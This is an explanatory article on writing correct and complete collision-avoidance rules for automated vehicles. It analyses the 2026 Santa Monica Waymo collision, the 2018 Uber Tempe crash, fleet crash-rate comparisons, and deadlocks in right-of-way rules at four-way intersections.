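# Writing accident-avoidance rules for traffic with several road users

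## What an accident-avoidance rule set is, and what correct and complete mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver's control. Most of what it does is routine, such as keeping to a lane or stopping at a red light, but it also needs instructions for avoiding a collision when the car and other road users are on course to hit one another. These instructions are its accident-avoidance rule set. For each situation it covers, the rule set specifies which actions the car must, may or must not take.

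A situation here means the positions, speeds, duties and possible next moves of all road users at one moment. A road user (engineers also say "actor") is anyone or anything moving in traffic whose behaviour affects the outcome, such as a car, bus, cyclist or pedestrian. The right instruction is often plain when there is only one other road user, but when there are several, a move that avoids one collision may cause another. Rule writers therefore have to check whether the rules are correct, contradict one another, and cover everything that can happen.

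### From sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the company Mobileye, divides an automated car's work into sensing, planning and acting. Between sensing and planning, the car also has to predict. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead, past a row of parked vehicles. Sensing turns camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar echoes into a list of objects, including the cyclist, 20 metres ahead and moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction adds what the cyclist may do next: ride straight on, or swing out around an opening door. Planning proposes a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. Acting converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats.

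In early systems, the rules were part of the planner. *A Computational Model of Driving for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reece and Shafer, 1991) described Ulysses, a program that drove a car in a traffic simulation. Each relevant traffic object, such as a speed-limit sign, a bend or a car in front, triggered a constraint on acceleration or lane choice. Ulysses combined the constraints, picked the permitted action that let the car go fastest, and repeated the process every 100 milliseconds.

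Many newer systems learn to drive from data. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls a system end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to a driving action or motion plan. Nobody writes rules for such a system about specific hazards, such as cyclists and car doors, but rules can still check what the learned driver proposes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard of five safety rules between a learned driver and the vehicle's controls. The guard leaves a command unchanged if it breaks no active rule, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that satisfies all active rules.

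Waymo's robotaxis also have a separate onboard layer that verifies trajectories. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned models generate these trajectories and predict what other road users will do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is itself partly AI, so it is more than a short list of rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such caution is needed because even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road has no refresh button. He was also criticising competitors' approach, but his point about the refresh button still holds.

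### Three properties, one example

Suppose an automated car is following another car, the leader, along a single-lane road while a truck comes up fast from behind. The leader brakes. The car has two rules, with numbers chosen for illustration:

- If the gap in front is too short, brake at 4 m/s² or more.
- If a vehicle behind is closing too fast, accelerate at 1 m/s² or more.

Each rule looks sensible alone, but in this situation both apply, and a car cannot slow down and speed up at once. A rule set is consistent if it never requires incompatible actions in the same situation, so this one is inconsistent.

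A rule set is complete if it gives an answer in every situation that can arise. These two rules are also incomplete, since neither applies when a child steps out from the kerb.

A rule set is correct if the actions it prescribes achieve what its authors and the public want, under stated assumptions. For example, "Brake for the leader" is correct if following drivers keep a safe distance, but may be wrong if they don't. Without the acceleration rule, the car brakes. If the truck driver behind it is alert and brakes too, there is no collision and the rule was right. If the truck driver is looking at a phone, the car avoids hitting the leader but the truck hits it from behind.

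These terms come from the study of software requirements, where "correct" has more than one meaning. In *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) distinguish a formal sense, consistent and complete, from a practical one, meeting the customer's goals. For traffic, the practical sense is the one that matters, and the "customer" has to include people outside the car. Zowghi and Gervasi also describe how adding a requirement to close a gap may create a contradiction, while deleting one to remove a contradiction may reopen the gap. In the truck example, the acceleration rule was there to deal with the truck, so deleting it leaves the rule set with nothing that does.

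A correct rule set can still allow collisions, because some are unavoidable. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, imagines an automated car stopped at a traffic signal with queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not avoid some kind of impact, though it might reduce the severity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car on a busy highway is surrounded by others, and remark that forbidding a car from ever being in that position amounts to keeping it in the parking lot. A single rule that the car must never leave the parking lot would be consistent and complete, but it would not be correct, because people want the car to take them somewhere.

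### Why completeness alone is cheap

As the parked car suggests, any list of rules can be made to cover every situation that can arise, however many gaps it has. Adding a last rule, "otherwise, brake," is enough, and writing it takes a few seconds and no knowledge of traffic.

Defaults like this are old and often sensible. In *Computer Controlled Cars*, an essay from around 1970, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a "dead man switch" that would stop the car if its computer failed to send a reassuring signal every tenth of a second. Stopping is probably the best option for a car whose computer has failed, but it may not be for a car in moving traffic. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are AI Learning Scenarios Unpredictable Enough?* describes a driverless shuttle that recognised an oncoming truck and stopped to avoid an accident. The truck's driver did not stop, so the shuttle's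 response was not enough to prevent one.

A cautious car can also surprise the driver behind it. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) reported a study in which automated cars had twice as many accidents as manually driven ones, usually because they drove too carefully. For example, one hesitated before turning right on red and another driver hit it from behind. The figure is for cars from a decade ago and is no guide to present crash rates, but the study does show that slowing down can itself cause accidents.

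Replacing the list with a formula does not remove the difficulty. Goodall considers a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right, which works only if the bus corrects its course. A simple way to choose is to score each trajectory X by its expected harm,

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x, s(x) is the severity of an outcome, and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes trajectory X. The car then takes the trajectory with the lowest score. Some trajectory always has the lowest score (ties aside), so the formula is complete and consistent from the day someone writes it down. Whether it is correct depends entirely on the severities and probabilities that go in, and Goodall regards the severities as the morally difficult part. Somebody has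 to put deaths, injuries and dented metal on one scale.

The hard task is therefore to make a rule set both complete and correct. A rule set can fall short because its logic has a gap, so that no rule fires in some situation, or because its writers did not foresee a situation, so that a rule written for something else fires. Zowghi and Gervasi relay a similar distinction from the software engineer Barry Boehm. A document is internally complete if it leaves nothing "to be determined" and refers to nothing undefined, and externally complete if it contains all the information the problem requires. Zowghi and Gervasi doubt that anyone can fully achieve external completeness, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself."

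A program can search for gaps in the logic. Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024), in *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, automatically check tables of if-then requirements before the system is built, and designers of aircraft collision-avoidance logic have also used formal checks of this kind. A program that has only the rules cannot find a gap in foresight, because the unforeseen situation does not appear in them. The rule "otherwise, brake" closes every gap in the logic, so the table passes its completeness check, but it also makes an unforeseen situation look the same as a foreseen one in which braking was chosen deliberately.

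MIT Sloan Management Review traces the shuttle's problem to a habit of designing for well-intentioned people who follow the rules. Stopping for an oncoming vehicle works well when its driver stops too. Rule writers can patch that case once they know of it, but Goodall calls continually adding rules somewhat futile because of new road designs, freak accidents and vehicle upgrades. Waymo also accepts that nobody can find every rare case on the road, and it tries to find some of them early with simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

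### Counting the cases

Suppose six other road users surround the car near a junction, and each can carry on, brake, accelerate, turn left or turn right. Any manoeuvre by one can coincide with any manoeuvre by the others, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 joint behaviours. An author who spent one minute on each would need about 260 hours to cover just one arrangement of road users at one set of speeds. With ten other road users, there are 5¹⁰ joint behaviours, or nearly 9.8 million. If the original six can each change manoeuvre once, there are 5¹², or about 244 million.

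Many of these combinations are harmless or very unlikely, and a designer can group others together, but writing out the answers by hand is still impractical.

A pairwise rule fixes what the car must do about one other road user at a time, so there is only one pair to consider for each other road user. Six road users with five manoeuvres each give 30 cases instead of 15,625 joint combinations. One more road user adds five cases, whereas it would multiply the number of joint combinations by five. The rules can also differ by type of road user. Other cars, pedestrians and cyclists behave differently and need different handling, according to a Communications of the ACM article on Google's early cars. An author can write one rule for cyclists and apply it to each cyclist in turn.

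Pairwise rules can conflict when the car has to obey all of them at once. The rules for the braking leader and the fast truck are each reasonable, but they contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this example as a warning. Resolving such a contradiction means considering all the vehicles together, which takes a lot of computation, so they choose definitions that avoid these contradictions and prove that the resulting pairwise rules can be combined.

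Checking the rules two at a time would not be enough either. A car on a narrow street might be able to brake hard, carry on or swerve left. One rule bans braking hard because a truck is close behind, another bans carrying on because a pedestrian is ahead, and a third bans swerving because a van is oncoming. Any two of these rules leave the car one action, but all three together leave it none. Zowghi and Gervasi criticise earlier work on inconsistency for assuming that contradictions always involve just two parts of a specification.

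### The claim about speed

A computer's speed might make up for some of this. The claim to test, that a computer may resolve a situation with several road users faster than a person could, combines three possible advantages. The computer might notice the hazard sooner, choose an action more quickly once it has noticed, or choose an action with a better outcome.

Perceiving a hazard sooner and deciding sooner both shorten the response time, which is the delay between when the hazard can first be perceived and when the vehicle begins to brake or steer. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres per second, so responding half a second sooner means it travels about 7 metres less before it begins to brake or steer. Response time does not measure how good the decision is, because a car can quickly begin the wrong manoeuvre.

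McCarthy's *Computer Controlled Cars* (1971; an archived copy has a file date of August 1971) is an early source for the claim that a computer could handle emergencies better than people, and for the difficulty of programming it to do so. McCarthy expected the computer to do better because its attention would not lapse and it could look to the side, underneath the car and behind every second. This is mostly an argument about perceiving sooner. McCarthy was much less optimistic about the driving programs, which the essay describes as the hardest part of the project and the hardest to schedule. *Computer Controlled Cars* says that a program that reliably handled every contingency would have to be "more complex than any ever written." A 1995 addendum calls an automatic chauffeur for aeroplanes much easier, because obstacle avoidance is much easier to program in the air.

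When Google revealed its self-driving cars in 2010, magazines repeated the claim more confidently. Physics Today's *Google developing robotic cars* (2010) summarised the view of Sebastian Thrun, who led the development, that robot drivers react faster than humans and do not get distracted, sleepy or drunk. The Week's *Google's robot cars* also quoted Google's engineers on the cars' all-round vision. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* went beyond reaction speed and attention, calling a robot "much better at making complex decisions in a split second". Its evidence was that the cars had had one accident in 140,000 miles, when somebody ran into the back of one at a red light. That accident did not test complex decisions, because the car was waiting at the light, and people had occasionally intervened in the driving during those miles.

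Goodall points out that a computer can work out the best way to crash much faster and more precisely than a human can, but it applies logic that programmers wrote months or years before, whereas a human driver decides at the time. If that logic is wrong, the car will quickly carry out the wrong manoeuvre.

Some parts of a modern automated driving system are slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that an automated car usually responds faster than a human driver, which is reasonable for ordinary braking. But for stranger scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision, Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret camera images using broad general knowledge. Waymo describes these models as "too slow for real-time control" and leaves the immediate driving to faster components. The computer's speed advantage is therefore likely to be smallest in unfamiliar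 situations that the people who wrote its rules did not foresee.

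## How much a fast reaction helped in the Santa Monica collision of 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder, and it has published speeds for both cases. These speeds allow a rough check on how much the computer's faster reaction helped.

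Two US agencies are investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls.

### The collision

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision using footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. The car, a Waymo Jaguar I-Pace with nobody on board, had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She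 fell, then walked to the kerb.

She came from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

The weather was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB's later account places it in the queue. In both accounts, a child came out from behind a large vehicle near a school at drop-off time.

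### From contact speeds to response times

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

Waymo's statement gives no response time for the car or the model, but the speeds imply how far apart they were. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v₀ to speed v covers the distance

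d = (v₀² − v²) / 2a.

At a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 mph (7.6 m/s) to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The Waymo car therefore braked over about 2 metres more than the modelled human. At 17 mph a car covers 2 metres in about 0.26 seconds, so Waymo's figures imply that its car began braking about a quarter of a second earlier.

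### The attentive human in the comparison

A reference driver is a mathematical model of a human driver, used as a benchmark for automated systems. Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but the description fits NIEON, a reference driver Waymo developed. The name stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", meaning a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard.

NIEON has one part that sets when the driver responds and another that sets what the driver does. The timing part comes from Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, who treat a response as a change of belief. A driver following another car expects it to carry on. If its brake lights come on unexpectedly and it starts to look bigger, the evidence against that belief builds up until the driver brakes. For each recorded conflict, two annotators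 marked the moment when the first surprising evidence appeared and the moment when it became conclusive. The time between them is the ramp-up time. Fitting a line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes, all with unimpaired drivers watching the road, gave

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

A hazard that becomes obvious at once has a ramp-up time of zero, so the predicted response time is 0.63 seconds. If that figure applied to the girl in Santa Monica, the Waymo car's response time would have been about 0.37 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the formula comes from rear-end conflicts and Waymo fits separate models to other kinds of conflict.

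The manoeuvre part of NIEON is simpler. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested a version whose braking builds up over about 0.3 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². It simulated braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. The best of the three outcomes counts as NIEON's result, as *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains. This makes NIEON harder to beat, because a real driver has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

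Measured human response times vary a lot. An influential 2000 review by Marc Green gave 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for events a driver expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected ones such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion. Engström and colleagues argue that no fixed number works, because drivers respond faster when the situation is more urgent. In four driving-simulator studies of a car braking ahead, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and their formula accounted for 62% of the variance in those averages. This matters beyond Waymo because the safe-distance formula in Mobileye's safety model also includes response time, and UN Regulation No. 157 uses a reference driver with a fixed response time.

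### NIEON's record in tests

Scanlon and colleagues simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, replacing one of the original drivers with the Waymo system. In 16 cases, another road user's surprising move forced the system to brake or swerve urgently. The Waymo system prevented 12 of these 16 collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

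Six cases still ended in a collision for the Waymo system, NIEON or both. In all six, another vehicle turned left across the responding car's path, and the Waymo system did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve when the vehicles collided.

All of these researchers worked for Waymo. Parts of the work have passed outside review, including the response-timing paper by Engström and colleagues, which the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* published in 2024. But an outsider cannot recompute the 14 mph figure without knowing the response time and braking that Waymo assumed for this collision.

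A more serious limitation is that NIEON takes over only once the conflict has begun. Until then it drives exactly as the Waymo car did. In one of the Chandler crashes, the human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while the simulated Waymo car was at the limit. NIEON therefore started at the limit, did not slow down before impact, and had a slightly higher injury risk than the human driver.

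Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision assumes a human driver who was also passing the queue at 17 mph, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

### What a slower approach would have done

The same formula gives a rough answer. Let t be the modelled human's response time in seconds. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the driver covers 7.6t metres before braking and another 1.2 metres while slowing to 14 mph, so the girl must have come into view about 7.6t + 1.2 metres ahead. From 12 mph (5.4 m/s), the same driver needs 5.4t + 1.8 metres to stop, and so would stop before reaching her if t is more than about 0.3 seconds.

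Because the contact speed is fixed at 14 mph, a longer response time implies that the girl came into view farther away, which makes the stop easier. All of the human response times given earlier are well over 0.3 seconds, so on these assumptions an ordinary attentive driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

The Waymo car would not have needed to go that slowly. It had 3.2 metres to brake, and stopping from 15 mph takes only 2.8 metres. At the speed limit that applied 12 metres earlier, it would have stopped just in time without reacting any faster.

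Suppose, for illustration, that the modelled human responds in 1 second and the Waymo car in 0.74 seconds. Under these assumptions, the girl comes into view about 8.8 metres ahead, and the outcomes are as follows.

| Approach speed | Response time 1 s | Response time 0.74 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits at 25 mph | hits at 24 mph |
| 17 mph | hits at 14 mph | hits at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | hits at 8 mph | stops 1.0 m short |
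| 12 mph | stops 1.6 m short | stops 3.0 m short |

At an approach speed of 17 mph, the faster response reduces the contact speed by 8 mph. A human driver who approached 2 mph slower would reduce it by almost as much. At 25 mph, which was legal there, the faster response makes hardly any difference.

These figures assume that full braking starts instantly and that both cars brake equally hard. If the Waymo car braked harder than the model, some of its advantage came from that and not from responding sooner. Letting the braking build up gradually for both, as NIEON does, hardly changes the result, with the difference becoming 1.9 metres, or 0.25 seconds. Waymo's speeds are also approximate.

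The calculation also assumes that the girl stays in the car's path and always appears at the same distance from the car. A slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. It would also have taken longer to reach her, and she was nearly across.

### The regulators' question

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into the car's approach, to find out whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency is also looking at how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of the system.

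Waymo says the lower impact speed demonstrates the safety benefit of its system. It also says the car behaved as expected, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). If so, nothing malfunctioned, and the remaining question is whether Waymo should have designed the car to go slower there.

It is not clear whether the car broke a speed limit. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, published by the local site Santa Monica Next, argues that it was probably speeding moments earlier, because it was doing 17 mph so soon after leaving a 15-mph zone. This is possible, but it does not follow from the published figures. With a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s², a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph before it had to brake. The Waymo had also recently turned, so it may still have been gaining speed. Its speed record should settle the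 question.

A rule to obey the posted limit applies to every street that has one, but on 24th Street it would have allowed 25 mph. A better rule would have to account for children the car cannot see yet. That is harder to write, because somebody must decide which vehicles the car should pass slowly, how slowly, at what times and how close to a school. A service whose cars always drove as if a child were about to run out would prevent some collisions, but few people would use it.

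Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported in March that the NTSB investigation was still open. As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only preliminary findings and had not named a probable cause. The agency intends to issue recommendations.

### What the collision says about the claim of speed

The Santa Monica collision is reasonable evidence that a computer can perceive a hazard and decide what to do in less total time than a person. Waymo's figures imply that its car reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive human would have, and that the gap would be larger for a distracted one. The figures do not separate the time gained by seeing the girl earlier from the time gained by deciding faster.

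The collision is weak evidence of how well the car makes decisions. Many road users were nearby, but only the girl was on course to hit the car, and braking was the obvious response. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that braking endangered anyone else, as it would have if a truck had been close behind.

Research on ReD, a newer reference driver that Waymo (2026) introduced in June 2026, is more directly relevant. ReD also models how a driver updates beliefs as a situation develops and chooses between braking and swerving. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, including a scenario in which an oncoming vehicle drifts into the driver's lane. In a simulator study, human drivers took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of the drift to begin braking or steering. Most crashed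 when the vehicle headed straight at them at a moderate angle, while those facing a steeper or shallower drift mostly escaped. Both groups had as much time, but at the moderate angle it was harder to tell where the other vehicle would end up.

The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs of that case. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many possible plans, the figure fell to 51.6%, so more computation did lead to better choices, at least in simulation. The model still crashed about half the time, and a large part of the reason was probably uncertainty about what the other driver would do, which a faster computer does not remove.

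In the preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), Schumann and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with a single other vehicle that did not react to the driver's actions. Waymo has an interest in this work too, because it employed four of the authors and paid for part of the research at Delft University of Technology, as the preprint discloses.

ReD may be more useful than NIEON for answering NHTSA's question, because Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. If Waymo simulated ReD driving up 24th Street from the corner, with the model setting a careful speed, the result would be more informative about the collision than the 14 mph figure is.

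### Tempe, where the computer was slow

An automated system can also respond much later than a person. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report describes what the software did in the last seconds before the collision.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, the car was then roughly 110 metres away and had plenty of time to stop, since hard braking would have stopped it in about 24 metres.

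The software switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road, and for much of the time it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

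The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It still did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency response. The car had been producing false alarms, and the delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

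The car's response time was 5.4 seconds, measured from the first radar detection. An attentive driver might not have seen her that early in the dark, but would probably have started braking before the car did. By the simple formula used for Santa Monica, even full braking at the 1.2-second mark would have almost stopped the car before it reached her.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber was using the delay to try to solve a real problem, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a rear-end crash. Engström and colleagues describe the same trade-off in human drivers, who respond quickly but overreact if they act on very little evidence, and may respond too late if they wait for more. But Uber delayed every emergency response by the same amount, including those that could not wait.

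Uber's car was an early prototype, and its failures are weak evidence about current systems. They still show that a car can detect something early and respond late. The car encountered only one pedestrian, on a nearly empty road, so the number of road users didn't make the problem hard.

### Crash rates for whole fleets

Researchers cannot tell from individual collisions how often a system does well or badly, so they use crash rates over many miles. They divide a driverless fleet's crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities.

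Waymo's *New Study* summarises a comparison of this kind, which divides crashes into 11 types and covers 56.7 million miles with no human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The fleet has since passed 200 million miles.

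These differences are so large that only a very large error in the human estimates could account for them. However, Waymo's own researchers carried out the comparison. Waymo has to report even slight contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the human rates need a correction. Of the collisions in Waymo's safety data, 43% changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and Waymo says nobody can estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty. Comparisons of injury crashes are therefore more reliable. Deaths are too rare to compare precisely, since the United States has only a little more than one road death per 100 million vehicle miles.

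Average human crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, so a fleet can beat that average by a wide margin and still do only slightly better than an attentive driver, as the Chandler simulations suggest.

Kusano and colleagues warn that a good overall rate may also hide poor results in a particular type of collision or with a particular kind of road user. Waymo therefore sets separate benchmarks for groups of similar scenarios. It does not require its system to beat NIEON in every variation because it considers that impractical.

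A low crash rate does not show that a car is good at resolving conflicts between several road users, because the car may simply get into fewer of them. The Chandler study gives an idea of how much this matters. In 36 cases, the simulated Waymo car had to deal with another road user's mistake and had some chance of avoiding the crash. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by noticing early and easing off, and another 12 by braking or swerving urgently.

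That study reveals little about the harder decisions either. Scanlon and colleagues considered only the first collision in each crash and at most two participants in it. If a car had hit a pedestrian and then swerved into a bus, the second collision would not have counted. To judge the decision to swerve, an investigator needs to know what everyone nearby was doing, what else the car could have done and what each option would have led to, and a crash rate doesn't include that information.

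## Right of way when several cars meet at a crossroads

In Santa Monica and in Tempe, the automated car had one pedestrian to avoid. When several cars reach a crossroads without lights or signs at about the same time, their drivers also have to settle who goes first. The California driver handbook has three main rules for this:

- Yield to traffic that is already in the intersection.
- Otherwise, yield to whoever arrived first.
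- If two vehicles arrive at the same time, yield to the one on your right.

These pairwise rules work well for two cars, but with three or four they can leave every driver waiting for another one.

### The handbook rules in logic

Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, translated these rules into a formal specification, a version precise enough for a program to apply. In their model, a car is "at" the intersection from its arrival until it enters, and "in" the intersection from then until it leaves. Car A must yield to car B if any of these conditions holds (∧ means "and"):

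- at(A) ∧ in(B)
- at(A) ∧ at(B) ∧ earlier(B, A)
- at(A) ∧ at(B) ∧ same time(A, B) ∧ on the right of(B, A)

The handbook leaves some of these terms open, so Karimi and Duggirala had to define them. They count B as on A's right if B's direction of travel is between 30 and 150 degrees anticlockwise from A's. "Yield" has several meanings in the handbook, as it can in statutes. For these crossroads, Karimi and Duggirala took it to mean that the car stops and waits. Under the arrival and right-hand rules, the yielding car waits until the other car enters. If another car is already inside the crossroads, the yielding car waits only if that car's path overlaps the lane it will use.

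They wrote the rules in answer set programming, a style of programming in which the author states what follows from what and a solver works out the consequences. One of their rules is

`atTheIntersection(V) :- arrived(V), not entered(V).`

This means V is at the intersection if it has arrived and nothing shows that it has entered. The solver combines rules like this with facts, such as when each car arrived and which way it signalled. It returns an answer set, a collection of only those statements that the rules and facts support. If the set includes the statement that a car must stop to yield, the car stops. The whole specification is about 150 lines long.

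Karimi and Duggirala tested it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A monitor at each intersection recorded arrivals, entries and exits, and the solver had to run again only when something new happened. With 120 vehicles in a virtual town, the simulation ran at about 40 frames per second on a laptop. CARLA's own controller lets one vehicle through an unsignalled intersection at a time, whereas the new controller let cars cross together if their paths did not conflict. Karimi and Duggirala say this made the traffic more realistic and increased its flow, but they judged the behaviour by watching it and give no figures for the flow.

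The simulation is good evidence that a computer can apply these rules in real time. However, the same controller directed every vehicle, and all of them signalled correctly and never reversed, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the rules would work on real streets.

### Four cars arrive together

Suppose cars from the south, east, north and west all arrive at the same moment. The driver from the south has the car from the east on the right and must yield to it. By the same rule, east yields to north, north to west, and west to south. Each car has to wait for another to enter, so none may go, a situation computer scientists call a deadlock.

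The scenarios that Karimi and Duggirala describe do not include a tie on all four approaches, but their definitions imply that the solver would return an answer set in which all four cars must stop. The rules are consistent in this case because no car receives incompatible instructions, and complete because every car receives an instruction, but they are not correct because the drivers want to cross.

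Faster computers do not prevent deadlock at a crossroads. Four automated cars could each compute within a millisecond that they have to wait for another car, and then all wait indefinitely.

The four cars would be stuck even if they all wanted to turn right and their paths never crossed, because the arrival and right-hand rules in the model do not check whether paths cross. One car would have to break the rules to end the deadlock, since Karimi and Duggirala count entering while obliged to stop as a violation. If the south car goes, the rules then let the west car follow once its path is clear, then the north car, then the east car.

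If we draw an arrow from each car to every car it must yield to, and the arrows contain no cycle, then at least one car may go. To see why, suppose every car had to yield, so that each had at least one arrow leaving it. We could start at any car and keep following arrows, and because the number of cars is finite, we would eventually return to a car we had already visited, which makes a cycle. Checking the cars two at a time will not find the four-car cycle, because in each pair at least one car does not have to yield to the other.

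If the cars tie exactly and only these three rules apply, a cycle can form at an ordinary crossroads only with all four cars, because facing cars are not on each other's right. At a Y-shaped junction with three equal angles, three cars are enough.

### Three cars and a half-second tolerance

Exact ties are rare, and drivers cannot measure arrival times exactly, so a practical rule needs a tolerance. Suppose "the same time" means within 0.5 seconds, and cars arrive from the south at 0 seconds, from the east at 0.4 and from the north at 0.8. The car from the north is turning left and the others are going straight on, so each path crosses the other two.

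- South and east arrive 0.4 seconds apart, which counts as a tie. East is on the right, so south yields to east.
- East and north also arrive 0.4 seconds apart. North is on the right, so east yields to north.
- South arrives 0.8 seconds before north, which is not a tie. North yields to south.

Again no car may go, even though there are only three and no two arrive at exactly the same moment. This happens because the south car ties with the east car and the east car ties with the north car, but the south car does not tie with the north car. A smaller tolerance makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. With a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, arrivals at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 seconds would produce the same cycle.

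Karimi and Duggirala avoid this cycle by dividing time into steps and treating two arrivals as simultaneous if they fall in the same step. With half-second steps, south and east arrive in the first step and north in the second. North then yields to the other two, south yields to east, and east goes first.

This works only if all the cars share a clock. Suppose the eastern car's clock is a quarter of a second out, so that its steps change at 0.25 and 0.75 seconds. By that clock, the southern car arrived a step earlier, so the eastern car waits for it. The southern car, using the original clock, registers a tie and waits for the eastern one. If they swap clocks, the rule lets both cars go, which is worse. The simulation avoided this problem because one monitor at each intersection timed all the arrivals.

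Left turns cause a further difficulty. In Karimi and Duggirala's model, two facing cars that arrive together may both enter, even if one is turning left across the other's path. Californian law closes this gap by requiring a driver turning left to yield to oncoming traffic that is close enough to be a hazard. But if cars arrive from the south, east and north at the same time and the northern car is turning left, the southern car must yield to the eastern one, the eastern to the northern, and the northern to the southern because of its turn. The rule that closes the gap therefore creates a new cycle, the kind of trade-off Zowghi and Gervasi described.

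### German and American law

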